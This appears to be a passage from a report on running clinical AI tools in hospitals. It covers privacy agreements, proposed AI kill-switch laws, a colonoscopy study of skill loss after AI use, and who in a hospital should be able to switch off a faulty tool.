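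*OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence has since begun to offer hospitals a formal arrangement that includes support for business associate agreements, the contracts US privacy law requires before an outside company handles a hospital's patient data. Such an agreement could resolve the privacy problem at a hospital like Monument, but it would not establish whether OpenEvidence's answers are accurate. The *JAMA* study did not assess accuracy either.

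### Withdrawal from above

A base-model supplier can stop a clinical product from working by retiring or shutting down the model it runs on, even if the supplier has no concern about the product itself. A planned retirement gives the product's vendor notice, but an emergency shutdown might not. Several bills before the US Congress in 2026 would make emergency shutdowns easier.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July, would require developers of the most advanced models to have a way to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic damage. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (*What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build*, The Indian Express, 2026). The bill had stalled by September 20. On September 18, California's governor ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch at state level.

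Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt the work that depends on it overnight. In the same article, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because many are likely to depend on the same few models. That risk would extend to small clinical vendors and the hospitals they supply. If several of a hospital's products ran on one base model, a single order to disable that model could stop the hospital's scribe, chart summaries and discharge letters at once.

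It is unclear whether any clinical product lost its base model in 2026 because the model's supplier suspended it or a government ordered customers to stop using the supplier. Hospitals might not recognise such a case because they would see only that a vendor's product had failed. They can prepare by asking each vendor which base model its product uses and what would happen if that model became unavailable within an hour. If the vendor keeps a second base model ready, the hospital should test the product with it in advance.

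### Loss of skill after using AI

Turning a model off is safe only if staff can work without it. They may have stopped doing the checks it replaced, or become worse at them. The main clinical evidence on loss of skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate*, a common measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen, and they raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

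Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The system automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool's introduction, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

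The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed almost the same, so there was no sign that doctors missed more of them.

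Other things changed along with the AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the fall remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out as a cause. The analysis covers 795 examinations before the tool arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which would have helped to separate the tool's effect from other changes that winter.

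In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The Hospitalist quoted study authors Budzyń and Romańczyk as seeing "a genuine change in behavior", but in December 2025 they were more cautious, describing the study as hypothesis-generating and calling for clinical studies to determine whether the effect is genuine.

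That reply answered several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one task may turn their attention to others, such as examining hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmless unless the hospital fails to maintain the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Another letter cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths, which suggests they were waiting for the marks instead of searching.

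The study also differs from a real shutdown because its doctors alternated between days with AI and days without. After a complete shutdown, they would work without it every day and might recover their skill within weeks, though the study did not measure this. Finding growths on a moving image is also a different skill from noticing that a patient on a ward is getting worse. The result is a good reason to measure how staff perform without a tool, but the drop of six percentage points does not apply to other tools.

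### When a faulty tool is still better than none

An invented example shows how loss of skill affects the decision to switch a model off. Before a hospital had a warning tool, its staff caught 80 of every 100 deteriorating ward patients in time. The tool now has a fault, and staff using it catch 82. Because they have come to rely on it, they would catch only 76 if it were switched off.

If the hospital turned the tool off, its staff would now catch 76 patients in every 100, six fewer than the 82 caught with the tool and four fewer than the 80 they caught before the hospital bought it. Managers might put the loss at only two if they compare 82 with the old figure of 80.

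The hospital could also avoid that loss with extra manual checks. Without the tool, staff miss 24 patients, and if the checks found a quarter of them, the number identified would return to 82. These checks need nurses, so the substitute workflow has to be ready before the shutdown. A working earlier version of the tool might do better still.

Staff may also regain their skill with practice. Suppose the hospital has 100 such patients a month, and staff catch 76 in the first month and one more each month after that, reaching 80 in the fifth. Over those five months, they would miss 10 more patients than if they had never had the tool. Switching the model off could be acceptable if the fault is getting worse or nobody can repair it, but it would be a poor choice if the vendor can deliver a fix on Thursday.

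Switching the tool off becomes the better choice, even without extra checks, once staff using it catch fewer than 76. This can happen if nurses assume that a patient is well because there has been no alert. Harm to one group may also not show in the total. If the tool starts missing every patient without a blood test, the overall figure might still be 82. The hospital could then turn the tool off for those patients only and check them manually. False alarms also matter because the nurses who answer them have less time for other patients.

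The hospital can make this comparison only if it knows how well its own staff perform with the tool switched off, and usually nobody measures this. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without the tool. Practice on simulated cases would avoid exposing patients to the weaker performance, but it might not reflect how staff behave on a busy ward.

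### Who should be able to stop a tool

One argument for letting any clinician stop a tool is that clinicians may be the ones who notice its faults. At Michigan, nurses noticed the problem, but the alerts continued until a committee acted. Factory workers can often stop a dangerous machine themselves, because someone could lose a hand while they wait for a manager. A clinician who can only ignore a tool's outputs cannot protect patients on other wards, where colleagues may still trust the tool. Staff may also report problems more readily if reporting has an immediate effect.

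The case for reserving the decision is that one clinician sees too few patients to judge a model. If a model working normally misses 20% of deteriorating patients, and 50 nurses each care for ten such patients, about six of the nurses would see it miss four or more by chance alone. Each of them would have an honest reason to stop a model that had not changed, and in the example above, every stop without extra checks would lower the number of patients caught. Some clinicians might also switch off a useful model because its alerts are annoying. If anyone could turn a model off or back on, staff might not know from one shift to the next whether it was running.

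The arguments against letting any clinician switch a model off are strongest for tools that patients depend on when nobody is watching, such as deterioration alerts. They are much weaker for an AI scribe, because a doctor who stops using one can write the note themselves. Any clinician should therefore be free to stop a scribe for their own patients.

A hospital could let the nurse in charge silence an alert tool on one unit until the end of the shift, if the unit immediately starts its manual checks and the stop automatically notifies the person on call. Only that person could turn the tool off for the whole hospital or extend the stop. Under this arrangement, Michigan's nurses would have had relief on the first bad night, and the committee would have seen that the problem was not confined to one ward when several units silenced their alerts in the same week. Someone with authority would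 have to answer the phone at night, but EU hospitals will need that anyway once the AI Act's duty to suspend risky devices applies to them in August 2028.
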